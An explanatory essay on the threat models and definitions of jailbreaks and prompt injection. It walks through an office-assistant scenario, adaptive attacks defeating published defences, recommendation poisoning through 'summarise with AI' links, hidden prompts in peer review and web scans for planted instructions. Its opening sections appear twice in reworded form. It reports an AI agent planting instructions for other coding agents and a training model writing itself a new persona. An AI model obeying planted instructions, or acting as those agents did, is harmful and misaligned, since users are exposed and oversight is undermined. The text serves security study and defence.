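# Why it is hard to state a precise threat model for prompt injection and jailbreaks in deployed language-model systems

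## What a threat model states, and how jailbreaks and prompt injections are defined

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting a likely next fragment and adding it. Companies build chatbots, coding tools and office assistants on such models and restrict what these products may do. The developer trains the model to refuse some requests, and the business that builds on the model adds rules in plain language. Someone who writes the right text can get around either kind of restriction. Practitioners call it a jailbreak when a user gets a model to produce what its developer forbids, and a prompt injection when someone's text overrides instructions that the product should have followed. They disagree on the boundary between the two.

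Security engineers use a threat model to specify who the attacker is, what the attacker controls, can see, and wants, and which outcomes count as a breach. A usable threat model also lists what the system must keep doing, because otherwise a mail program that deletes every message would count as secure.

### Why a security claim needs one

The taxonomy of machine-learning attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts attackers by goal, capability and knowledge. The goals are to make a system unavailable, corrupt its output, extract private information, or bypass restrictions on its use, a category NIST added for generative models. An attacker may control training data, send queries, edit documents or web pages that the system will later read, or change the model itself. Knowledge ranges from "white-box" (everything, including the model's internal parameters)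 to "black-box" (almost nothing). These combinations cover very different attackers, such as someone who can edit one web page but never sees the system's replies, and a paying user who can keep trying for hours.

Published threat models differ in these respects. *SoK* (2026), a study of robustness to jailbreaks, considers both a black-box attacker, who sees only the model's replies and adapts to them, and a white-box attacker, who computes directly on the target's parameters. It rules out access to the training data, retraining the model, and writing the opening of the model's reply. *AISA* (2026), which proposes a defence, considers an attacker who can develop attacks on open models but cannot see inside the target and does not know what defence is in place. A defence could therefore hold against the *AISA* attacker and fail against the white-box attacker in *SoK* without either result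 being wrong.

In October 2025, fourteen researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, showed how much the choice of attacker can matter when they tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) summarises the results. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates (the share of test cases in which the attack works) close to zero. When the researchers could tune their attacks to each defence, the rate passed 90% for most. For one defence, it was 0% against a fixed set of attacks and 99% against an automated search. The near-zero rates applied to an attacker who tries a prepared list and then gives up, so they did not show that the defences work under a threat model in which the attacker adapts.

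### The pixel bound

Earlier research on image classifiers had a threat model that fits on two lines. A classifier f assigns a label to an image x, which the computer stores as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1. The attacker may submit any altered image x′ in which each value stays within 8/255 of the original:

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every i.

That is eight steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, usually too few for a person to notice. The attack succeeds if f(x′) is a wrong label, and no further judgment is needed. If a researcher reports that a classifier withstands all such changes on, for example, 60% of a set of test images, anyone can refute the figure by finding changes within the limit that make the classifier mislabel more than 40% of them.

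*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, explains the reason for the bound. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, "dog" is the correct answer, so there has been no attack. The altered picture must therefore still show the same thing, and a small numerical distance is a convenient proxy for that. Researchers knew it was only a proxy and that real attackers can alter images in many other ways, so resistance to these small changes was necessary for security but not sufficient. Even this narrower problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

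Older attacks on classifiers aim to induce a wrong output, while jailbreaks aim to induce an unsafe one, according to *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023). A researcher can tell whether a classifier's output is wrong by comparing it with the test set's labels, but "unsafe" has no formal definition and no equivalent set of correct answers.

### Alice's assistant

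Suppose Alice uses an office assistant built on a language model. It reads her inbox, searches her documents, sends email in her name and keeps notes between sessions. One company, the developer, trained the model. Another, the operator, built the assistant and wrote its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before anything Alice types. The assistant is called an agent because it chooses actions and carries them out through tools.

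Alice asks a language-model assistant to read the latest email from a supplier and reply with the delivery date in the contract. The software around the model assembles a text from the system prompt, the notes from earlier sessions, and Alice's request, in that order. The model outputs a command to search the inbox. The software runs the search and adds the emails it finds to the end of the text. The model processes the longer text and outputs a command to search Alice's documents, and the software appends passages from the contract. The model then outputs a command to send an email, and the software sends it.

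By then the text contains writing by the operator, Alice, the supplier, whoever drafted the contract and the model itself. The model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes. Software can insert markers to show where each contribution starts, but those markers are tokens too. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov, Rando and colleagues, 2024) puts it as "everything is just text", and any input token can in principle influence every output token. Markers also help less than one might hope. Willison describes experiments in which the style of a passage affected whose text the model took it to be.

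An attacker on an image classifier could alter one image. In Alice's case, the attacker might be anyone who can get words into that sequence, and each possible attacker can write to a different part of it.

### Three definitions, and a case that keeps changing its name

Anwar and colleagues define the attacks by who set the restriction and who is trying to get around it. In a *jailbreak*, the user gets past restrictions set by the model's developer. In a *direct prompt injection*, the user gets past restrictions set by the application's builder. In an *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker is a third party who controls a data source that the model reads.

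For Alice's assistant, a jailbreak would be Alice obtaining something the developer trained the model to refuse. A direct injection would be Alice getting the assistant to ignore the operator's system prompt. In an indirect injection, a stranger would email Alice instructions for the assistant. When she asked for a summary of her mail, the assistant would also follow those instructions and leak her contract. Alice is the attacker in the first two cases and the victim in the third. NIST observes that a third party mounts an indirect injection and that the primary user is often the one harmed.

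Suppose the operator's system prompt forbids legal advice, the developer has no such rule, and Alice words a request so that the assistant still writes her a legal opinion on the supplier's contract. Is this a jailbreak, a prompt injection, or neither?

It is a direct injection under Anwar and colleagues' definitions because the operator set the rule. *From Models to Services* (2026) also calls it a direct injection, based on which trust boundary it crosses. Direct injection crosses the boundary between developer and user, while indirect injection crosses the one between instructions and data.

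The programmer Simon Willison, who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022, would also call it an injection, but for a different reason. In *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, Willison (2024) defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits the way an application concatenates its builder's trusted prompt with untrusted input. Without that concatenation, an attack is not prompt injection. He defines jailbreaking as an attack on safety filters built into the model itself, and Alice has not attacked those filters.

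Under NIST's 2025 taxonomy, Alice's request is both a direct prompt injection and a jailbreak. The taxonomy has a parent category, the "direct prompting attack", for any attack the primary user makes through queries. A direct prompt injection is a direct prompting attack in which the user's instructions come after more trusted ones, such as a system prompt. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack meant to get round restrictions on the model's output, and NIST counts system prompts among the means of restriction.

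*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), a taxonomy of attacks on language models, would not classify Alice's request as an injection. It limits the word to instructions that arrive through external sources such as web pages, files and tool descriptions, and groups direct interaction by the user with jailbreaking. In an October 2025 post that Willison quotes, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, used the word in much the same way, for attacks that hide instructions in websites, emails or other sources. *AISA* defines a jailbreak only by its result, as any user prompt that elicits "harmful, unsafe, or policy-violating content". Alice's request is a jailbreak under this definition if the operator's rule counts as policy, but the definition doesn't specify whether it does.

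OWASP, a non-profit that ranks prompt injection first on its list of risks for language-model applications, defines the term most broadly. According to the trade publication SC Media, its definition covers any user prompt that changes a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. This includes Alice's request and every ordinary jailbreak. *[WIP] Jailbreak Paradox* (2024) goes further and calls prompt injection "an alternative term for jailbreak".

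People and institutions have also changed how they define these terms. Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, credits a public exchange that included Willison and the researchers Riley Goodside and Kai Greshake with overturning the earlier view that jailbreaking was a subset of injection. An earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy placed jailbreaking under direct prompt injection, and Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called that a misclassification. The 2025 edition uses the new parent category instead. OWASP's 2023 account tied injection closely to jailbreaks, but by 2025 it distinguished direct from indirect injection more clearly and included examples with retrieved documents.

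Willison's best argument for distinguishing prompt injection from jailbreaking is that people who confuse them may buy the wrong protection. A vendor may sell a "prompt injection detector" trained on jailbreak attempts, which are full of requests for dangerous or offensive material. But an injected email might ask for the latest sales figures to be sent to an outside address. That is an ordinary office request, harmful only because of who wrote it and what the assistant can do, so the detector would be the wrong product for protecting Alice's inbox. Willison also thought injection was far more serious than jailbreaking, because jailbreaks mostly produced embarrassing screenshots. He made that judgement in March 2024, when models could do much less, and it has held up less well than his argument about detectors.

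How researchers define these terms also determines what they count. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* finds 472 mentions of prompt injection across 192 papers, under 47 fine-grained headings. The total would differ if it included direct injection by users.

Part of the trouble is probably that "jailbreak" mostly refers to the result of an attack, while "injection" mostly refers to the route the attack takes.

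## What a threat model states, and how jailbreaks and prompt injections are defined

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting a likely next fragment and adding it. Companies build chatbots, coding tools and office assistants on such models. The developer trains the model to refuse some requests, and the business that builds on it writes further rules in plain language. Someone can get past either kind of restriction by writing the right text. Practitioners call it a jailbreak when a user gets a model to produce what its developer forbids, and a prompt injection when someone's text overrides instructions that the product should have followed. They disagree about the boundary between the two.

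A threat model states who the attacker is, what they control, what they can see, what they want, and which outcomes count as a breach. A usable threat model also lists what the system must keep doing, because otherwise a mail program that protected users from malicious mail by deleting every message would count as secure.

### Why a security claim needs one

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) classifies attackers by goal, capability and knowledge. An attacker may aim to make a system unavailable, corrupt its output, extract private information or, in a category NIST added for generative models, get past restrictions on use. An attacker may be able to control training data, send queries, edit documents or web pages that the system will later read, or change the model itself. Knowledge ranges from "white-box" (everything,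 including the model's internal parameters) to "black-box" (next to nothing). The combinations describe very different attackers, such as someone who can edit one web page but never sees the system's replies, and a paying user who can keep trying for hours.

Published threat models differ in these ways. *SoK* (2026), a study of robustness to jailbreaks, considers a black-box attacker, who sees only the model's replies and adapts to them, and a white-box attacker, who computes directly on the model's parameters. Neither attacker can access the training data, retrain the model, or write the opening of its reply. *AISA* (2026), which proposes a defence, considers an attacker who may practise on open models but cannot see inside the target model and does not know what defence is in place. A defence could therefore hold against the *AISA* attacker and fail against the white-box attacker in *SoK*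 without either result being wrong.

In October 2025, fourteen researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, showed how much the threat model can matter by testing twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) summarises the results. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates (the share of test cases in which the attack works) close to zero. When the researchers could tune their attacks to each defence, the rate passed 90% for most. One defence went from 0% against a fixed set of attacks to 99% against an automated search. The near-zero rates applied to an attacker who tries a prepared list and then gives up, so they did not support claims about a threat model in which the attacker adapts to the defence.

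### The pixel bound

Earlier research on image classifiers had a threat model that fits on two lines. A classifier f assigns a label to an image x, which the computer stores as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1. The attacker may submit any altered image x′ in which each value stays within 8/255 of the original:

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every i.

The allowed change is eight steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, usually too few for a person to notice. The attack succeeds if f(x′) is a wrong label, with no further judgment needed. If a researcher reports that a classifier withstands all such changes on 60% of a set of test images, anyone can refute the figure by finding allowed changes that make the classifier mislabel more than 40% of them.

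*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, explains the reason for the bound. The correct label depends on the input. If the attacker swaps a photograph of a cat for one of a dog, "dog" is the correct answer and there has been no attack. The altered picture must therefore still show the same thing, and a small numerical distance is a convenient proxy for that. Researchers knew it was only a proxy. Real attackers can change an image in many other ways, so passing the test was necessary for security but not sufficient. Even so, the problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

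*Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) distinguishes attacks on classifiers, which aim to induce a wrong output, from jailbreaks, which aim to induce an unsafe one. A researcher can identify a wrong output by checking it against the test set's labels, but "unsafe" has no equivalent labels and no formal definition.

### Alice's assistant

Suppose Alice uses an office assistant built on a language model. It reads her inbox, searches her documents, sends email in her name and keeps notes between sessions. One company, the developer, trained the model. Another, the operator, built the assistant and wrote its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before anything Alice types. The assistant is called an agent because it chooses actions and carries them out through tools.

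Alice asks the assistant to read the latest email from a supplier and reply with the delivery date in the contract. The software around the model combines the system prompt, the notes from earlier sessions and Alice's request, in that order, into one text. The model outputs a command to search the inbox. The software runs the search and adds the emails it finds to the end of the text. The model processes the longer text and outputs a command to search Alice's documents, and the software appends passages from the contract. The model then outputs a command to send an email, and the software sends it.

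By then the text contains writing by the operator, by Alice, by the supplier, by whoever drafted the contract and by the model itself. The model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Software can insert markers to show where each contribution starts, but those markers are tokens as well. Anwar, Saparov, Rando and colleagues (2024) write in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* that "everything is just text", and any token in the input can in principle influence every token of the output. Markers are also not fully reliable. Willison describes experiments in which the style of a passage affected whose text the model took it for.

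Someone attacking an image classifier had one image to alter. In Alice's case, the attacker might be anyone who can get words into that sequence, and different people can add text to different parts of it.

### Three definitions, and a case that keeps changing its name

Anwar and colleagues define the attacks by who set the restriction and who is trying to get around it. In a *jailbreak*, the user gets around restrictions that the model's developer set. In a *direct prompt injection*, the user gets around restrictions that the application's builder set. In an *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker is a third party who controls a data source that the model reads.

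Alice would be jailbreaking her assistant if she got it to provide something the developer trained the model to refuse. She would be carrying out a direct injection if she got it to ignore the operator's system prompt. In an indirect injection, a stranger would send her an email containing instructions. When Alice asked for a summary of her mail, the assistant would follow those instructions and leak her contract. Alice is the attacker in the first two cases and the victim in the third. NIST notes that an indirect injection often harms the system's primary user.

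Suppose the operator's system prompt forbids legal advice, the developer has no such rule, and Alice words a request so that the assistant writes her a legal opinion on the supplier's contract anyway. Is this a jailbreak, a prompt injection, or neither?

It is a direct injection under Anwar and colleagues' definitions, because the rule came from the operator. *From Models to Services* (2026) also classifies it as direct, but on the basis of trust boundaries. Direct injection crosses the boundary between developer and user, while indirect injection crosses the boundary between instructions and data.

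The programmer Simon Willison, who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022, would also call it an injection, for a different reason. In *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, Willison (2024) defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits the way an application concatenates its builder's trusted prompt with untrusted input. Without that concatenation, there is no prompt injection. He defines jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into the model itself, which Alice has not attacked.

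Under NIST's 2025 taxonomy, Alice's request is both a direct prompt injection and a jailbreak. Both are types of "direct prompting attack", which the primary user makes through queries. In a direct prompt injection, the user's instructions come after more trusted ones, such as a system prompt. A jailbreak is meant to get around restrictions on the model's output, and NIST counts system prompts among the means of restriction.

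*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), a taxonomy of attacks on language models, would not class Alice's request as an injection. It limits the term to instructions that arrive through external sources such as web pages, files and tool descriptions, and treats direct interaction by the user as jailbreaking. In an October 2025 post quoted by Willison, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, similarly described prompt injection as attackers hiding instructions in websites, emails or other sources. *AISA* defines a jailbreak only by its result, as any user prompt that elicits "harmful, unsafe, or policy-violating content". Alice's request is therefore a jailbreak if the operator's rule counts as policy, which the definition leaves open.

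The broadest definition comes from OWASP, a non-profit body that puts prompt injection first in its list of risks for language-model applications. According to SC Media, a trade publication, the definition covers any user prompt that changes a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. Under this definition, Alice's request is a prompt injection, and so is every ordinary jailbreak. *[WIP] Jailbreak Paradox* (2024) calls prompt injection "an alternative term for jailbreak".

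People and institutions have also revised their definitions. Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, credits a public exchange that included Willison and the researchers Riley Goodside and Kai Greshake with overturning the earlier view that jailbreaking was a subset of injection. An earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy placed jailbreaking under direct prompt injection, which Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called a misclassification. The 2025 edition uses the new parent category instead. OWASP's 2023 account tied injection closely to jailbreaks, and by 2025 it distinguished direct from indirect injection more clearly and included examples with retrieved documents.

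Willison's best argument for distinguishing prompt injection from jailbreaking is that confusing them can lead people to buy the wrong protection. A vendor may sell a "prompt injection" detector trained on jailbreak attempts, which typically ask for dangerous material. That would be the wrong product for protecting Alice's inbox, where an attacker's email might ask for the latest sales figures to be sent to an outside address. Such a request reads like ordinary office email and is harmful only because of who wrote it and what the assistant can do. In March 2024, Willison also judged prompt injection to be far more serious than jailbreaking, because jailbreaks mostly produced embarrassing screenshots. Models could do much less then, and that judgement now holds up less well than his argument about detectors.

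How researchers define these terms also determines what they count. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* finds 472 mentions of prompt injection across 192 papers, under 47 fine-grained headings. The count would differ if it included injection by users.

Much of the trouble arises because "jailbreak" mostly refers to a result and "injection" mostly refers to a route, so one event can be both. If a stranger's email leads Alice's assistant to write something the developer forbids, the route was an injection and the result was a jailbreak. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) separates the terms but says jailbreaking can be "a subclass or goal" of injection. Willison insists on keeping the terms apart, but points out that many chat products keep some safety rules in the system prompt, where an injection can reach them.

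"Jailbreak" and "prompt injection" are therefore poor shorthand for a threat model. The distinction Anwar and colleagues draw between them is the most useful, because it at least identifies the attacker and, when the attacker is the user, whose rule they broke. It does not specify what the attacker can write, or when an instruction in an email is an ordinary business request, such as a supplier asking for confirmation by Friday.

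### A database flaw or a confused deputy

Willison took the word "injection" from SQL injection, an old flaw in websites, and NIST also describes prompt injection and SQL injection as similar. SQL is a language programs use to query databases. A vulnerable website inserts whatever a visitor types directly into a database command, so a visitor who types SQL can run their own commands. In both flaws, the system treats data that someone supplies as an instruction.

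In December 2025 David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two flaws is dangerous. David C had noticed that security professionals who knew SQL injection well were misunderstanding prompt injection. SQL injection can be fixed with a "parameterised query", in which the program sends the command and the visitor's text to the database engine separately. The engine handles commands and data differently, so it can never interpret the text as a command.

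A language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. It predicts the next token from the tokens so far, whoever wrote them. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and an applicant gets the model's approval by hiding a sentence addressed to it in the CV. Developers can train a model to favour instructions over data, mark the data for it, or scan for suspicious passages. But each of these methods adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

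The NCSC post instead compares prompt injection to the *confused deputy* problem, in which someone tricks a program into using its authority for them because they lack that authority themselves. Alice's assistant is allowed to open her documents and send her mail. The stranger is not, but can write to the assistant. Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, whereas a language model is, in David C's phrase, "inherently confusable". Builders should therefore plan for the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools, and put conventional, non-AI limits on those tools. David C also cites a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should keep only that person's privileges. Under this rule, Alice's assistant could not search her contracts or send mail as her while a stranger's email was in the sequence,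 so it could not do the job she gave it, which was to answer the supplier.

This advice is a better basis for a threat model than any definition based on what an injected instruction looks like, because an engineer can list tools and permissions. The forecast is less certain than the advice because it rests on how present models work. David C hedges it, and Anwar and colleagues treat a robust separation of instructions from data as an open research question. They discuss a design by Willison in which a planning model never reads third-party text and a second, quarantined model does. The deputy analogy also fits only part of the subject. When Alice extracts her legal opinion, the assistant is right to treat her as someone who may instruct it, and the problem is what she asked for.

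### Harder to define, to solve and to evaluate

Anwar and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had formalised the freedom or goals of an attacker on a language model. Two years later, Rando and colleagues warned that another decade of research across the whole field may produce no meaningful progress, because the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate.

Limiting how far an attack could change an image's pixels made sense for classifiers because the right label depended on the image. A developer who forbids some kind of output from a language model wants it never to appear, whatever the input, so there is no original message that an attack must stay close to. Researchers almost always let the attacker write anything. Attackers have also gained other powers, such as retraining the model. Retraining a classifier until it gives wrong answers would prove nothing, but retraining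 a language model is a real attack because a person who wants forbidden information from it does not care what else it can still do afterwards. Some successful attacks give the attacker nothing new, as when a user supplies a harmful passage and has the model repeat it, and there is no agreed standard for which inputs of this sort to exclude.

Automated methods for finding the worst-case input also work less well on language models than on image classifiers. An attacker on an image classifier can calculate which way to change each pixel, and attacks that did this reliably found the worst case. A language model's input is made of discrete tokens, harm has no formula to maximise, and people are still better than automated methods at finding the most damaging inputs. A defender who cannot search for the worst case ends up training against known attacks.

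Without a precise threat model, defences are also hard to evaluate. Researchers commonly ask another language model to judge whether an answer was harmful, and many of these judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. A defence that filters outputs by criteria similar to the judge's can look nearly perfect while missing the same harmful answers the judge misses. Evaluations also have to measure usefulness, which varies with the user, because a defence that refuses everything is perfectly safe. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so last month's result may apply to a system that no longer exists.

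Prompt injection is a partial exception, though Rando and colleagues are slightly inconsistent about it. They list defining success among its difficulties, yet they also write that the goal is often clear, such as making the agent send an email it had no authority to send. A test harness can check whether an email was sent, but it is harder to tell from a log whether Alice had authorised it. The range of possible attacks is as unbounded as for jailbreaks, and a fair test needs a realistic office environment with working tools and several rounds of action.

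Rando and colleagues respond to several opposing views. One is that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than protecting classifiers, because a classifier must recognise guacamole and never mistake a cat for it, whereas a model only has to avoid explaining how to build a bomb. They reply that a harmful request can be phrased in a great many ways, and that an attacker can split it into questions that each look innocent. Another view is that the problem is shrinking, since newer models have been shown to be harder to attack. They accept that this may be true of the average attack, but argue that it doesn't tell us much about the worst one. The test of twelve defences supports them, because fixed and adaptive attacks produced such different results. Others think that layers of filters and some secrecy will reduce failures enough. Rando and colleagues agree that this benefits users, but object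 that outsiders cannot test defences that are kept secret.

The most serious remaining objection is that real attackers ignore pixel bounds, so by studying unbounded attackers the field may have moved from toy problems to the actual danger. Rando and colleagues agree that showing someone can manipulate a deployed product is valuable when the harm is clear and immediate, even if nobody can define the harm exactly. But they want papers to declare whether they aim at real-world security or scientific understanding. For scientific understanding, they favour small, formal problems, such as jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length. If researchers cannot make progress on those, they have little hope with the broader ones.

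A bounded problem for Alice's assistant might limit the attacker to one email of at most 200 words, written with knowledge of the system prompt but without seeing any replies. A breach would be any message the assistant sends to an address Alice did not name, and the assistant must still complete a fixed list of her ordinary tasks. Two laboratories could compare defences on this problem and agree on whose did better. A real attacker could send a second email or a longer one, so a defence that passed would have met only a necessary condition for security, as with the pixels.

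## Who the attacker is

The bounded problem for Alice's assistant had one attacker, a stranger who sends a single email. But at least six kinds of people could misuse the assistant or turn it against someone, and they differ in whom they hurt and whose rules they break.

| Attacker | Example | Who suffers | Whose rules the attack breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| User against developer | Alice gets the model to write something its developer forbids | Usually people outside the conversation, sometimes the developer | The developer's |
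| User against operator | Alice gets a legal opinion that the system prompt rules out | The operator, and Alice if the opinion is wrong | The operator's |
| Outsider against user | A stranger's email leads the assistant to send out Alice's contract | Alice and her employer | Alice's, since she never asked for it |
| Insider | A colleague's document leads the assistant to reveal files the colleague may not open | Alice or her employer | The employer's |
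| Operator against users | The system prompt steers Alice to a supplier that pays the operator | Alice | Perhaps the developer's terms, perhaps consumer law |
| Stranger, through an unwitting user | Alice pastes in a prompt she has not read | Alice | Alice's, though the text arrives as her own request |

Anwar et al.'s three definitions cover the first three rows, and the fourth if a colleague counts as a third party. They do not cover the fifth, in which the operator steers Alice towards a paying supplier. The operator has no defence to get past, because the model is following its system prompt as its developer intended. Training the model to obey system prompts more strictly would leave Alice worse off.

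The developer can be the victim of a jailbreak. In August 2026 Willison described a paper in which researchers used the ordinary customer interfaces of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to recover model reasoning that the companies return only in encrypted form. The companies were the obvious victims, because competitors might want to read that reasoning. After the companies acknowledged the report, the researchers could no longer repeat the attack.

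Insiders can do damage without malice. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, urge builders to write down a realistic attacker model before building anything, and they treat people as a weak link in three roles. A user may send malicious requests, an administrator may set permissions too loosely, and a developer may introduce a bug that skips a permission check. The last two can happen by accident. They also observe that attackers on language models tend to be unsophisticated and need only plain English, so a threat model can't exclude Alice's colleagues for lacking technical skill.

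In two incidents in 2026, a model wrote the injected instructions without a human attacker. In July the UK's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents when one of them tried and failed to get malicious code into a real open-source project, which it had apparently mistaken for part of the exercise. During the attempt, it planted an instruction meant for other coding agents. In September OpenAI reported that a model in training, while summarising its own work so far, had added instructions giving itself a new persona. OpenAI saw no effect on the model's later behaviour and described such cases as extremely rare. Willison, who quotes both reports, classifies both incidents as prompt injection.

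### Businesses that want a recommendation

Many web pages now have a button to summarise the page with AI. The button links to the reader's own assistant, with a request already filled in. Microsoft (2026) found that some of these requests also include an instruction to remember the company behind the page as a trusted source in future. An assistant that keeps notes between sessions may store this as if it were the user's own preference.

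Over 60 days, Microsoft researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct requests of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. All 31 were "real companies, not hackers or scammers", and one was a security vendor. Free tools for adding such buttons are marketed as a way to increase a site's visibility.

OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, gives Microsoft's count of companies as over 50, apparently confusing companies with requests. Microsoft was also counting attempts. It reports that their effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier cases. The disasters in its report, such as a small business putting its reserves into cryptocurrency on a biased assistant's advice, are hypothetical.

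Microsoft classes the practice as an attack and compares it to adware, which also persists without the user's clear consent and keeps promoting a brand. CSO Online's *Companies are using 'Summarize with AI' to manipulate enterprise chatbots* (2026) calls it "currently legal". To the assistant, the button's text looks like a request from the user. Alice might well tell her assistant to trust a particular trade journal in the same words the button uses. But when she clicks the button, she doesn't know what it is sending, and the assistant can't tell this from the text. Microsoft's label still seems right, because a company that wanted Alice's consent could show her the request and ask.

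### Hidden text in peer review

People who would not think of themselves as hackers have planted text in other documents too. *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) reports that a US court filing contained white text on a white background, a trick website owners used 25 years ago to fool search engines. Peer review is the best comparison, because authors and conference organisers have hidden similar text for opposite purposes.

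In 2025 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) learned that some authors had hidden prompts in their papers asking AI models for favourable reviews. ICML's *Publication Ethics* calls this scientific misconduct. It rejects the excuse that the prompts would affect only reviewers who broke ICML's ban on writing reviews with AI. It compares the prompts to bribes, which are wrong to offer even though reviewers are not supposed to take them. ICML found a handful of cases among accepted papers but did not reject them, because the conference was about a week away. The statement accepts hidden prompts that are only meant to detect AI reviewing.

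One author who had hidden a prompt told the Blog of the APA (2025) that, in hindsight, a prompt that did not benefit its author might have avoided the risk of rejection. But the author also thought any prompt had to be sneaky, because a reviewer who noticed it could easily work around it.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers themselves hid prompts in papers in 2026 to catch reviewers who had agreed not to use AI but did. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000 and hid an instruction telling any model to use both in its review. The chance of drawing any particular pair was below one in ten billion. They put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001, and a person also checked every flagged case. They caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1% of all reviews, and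 rejected 497 papers because the reviewer designated for the submission had broken the agreement.

Technically, this was an indirect prompt injection with the reviewer as the victim. In the organisers' experiments, most models complied more than 80% of the time. By ICML's standard, however, the organisers were enforcing a rule that the reviewers had broken. ICML draws the same distinction for authors. Its 2026 instructions to reviewers forbid authors from using prompt injection, but an update of 14 February says it will not penalise papers whose prompts merely try to detect AI reviewing.

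ICML therefore judges hidden text by its purpose, which a model cannot reliably determine. A model that ignored all hidden text would resist the dishonest authors, but it would also have made the organisers' check useless.

Human readers have the same difficulty. The organisers of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, also hid prompts in papers under review in 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the text. He withdrew his flag on the paper after finding hidden prompts in a second one and reading a discussion online. The organisers tell reviewers who notice the prompts not to penalise the papers. Auer objects that the trap treats reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML,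 reports overwhelming support from researchers tired of colleagues who paste in AI-generated reviews.

### What scans of the web have found

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, mostly from the public archive Common Crawl, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. About half of the 31,206 matches were harmless, such as tutorials and news articles about injection. The other 15,387 were planted instructions, found on 11,722 pages.

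That is a very small share of the web. Common Crawl supplied 9,676 of the pages, or about eight in every million addresses searched. The rest came from two services that catalogue machines connected to the internet. The researchers retrieved only material matching their search phrases from those services, so those pages can't be used to estimate how common the practice is. The count is a lower bound, since the search could miss pages that use unusual wording, are in other languages or require a login.

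The planted instructions had several aims, and some had more than one:

- 8,894 tried to disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce rubbish.
- 4,093 tried to stop it reusing personal or copyrighted material.
- 3,096 tried to get AI visitors to reveal themselves.
- 1,521 promoted a product, source or person.
- 13 tried to extract secrets or a system prompt.

Another 2,632 told the model to drop its task without any clear further purpose.

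Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, and content protection and bot detection as defensive. That line is hard to draw from the text alone. Site operators had placed about 80% of the instructions on their own sites, and the main targets were scrapers, which collect web content automatically. A site owner who feeds rubbish to a scraper may regard it as self-defence, since many scrapers ignore the owner's stated wishes about access. But Alice might ask her assistant to summarise the same page, and she would get the rubbish too. By her standard it is an attack, even if the owner only meant to keep scrapers away.

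In April 2026, Google published the results of scanning several versions of Common Crawl for planted instructions. It found pranks, guidance meant to improve AI summaries, search promotion, attempts to keep AI agents away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or destroy files. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finished loading. Even among the destructive attempts, Google mostly saw unsophisticated experiments and pranks by individual site authors. It did not publish a count for each category, so the share of pranks and tests can't be calculated.

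Google reported a 32% increase in its malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026 but gave no starting count, so this could mean a rise from 25 cases to 33, or from 2,500 to 3,300. Google's headings apply "malicious" only to theft and destruction, whereas Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* also lists search manipulation and attempts to keep agents out under malicious intent. A reader who applied the 32% to the longer list would think that Google had measured a broader category than it did.

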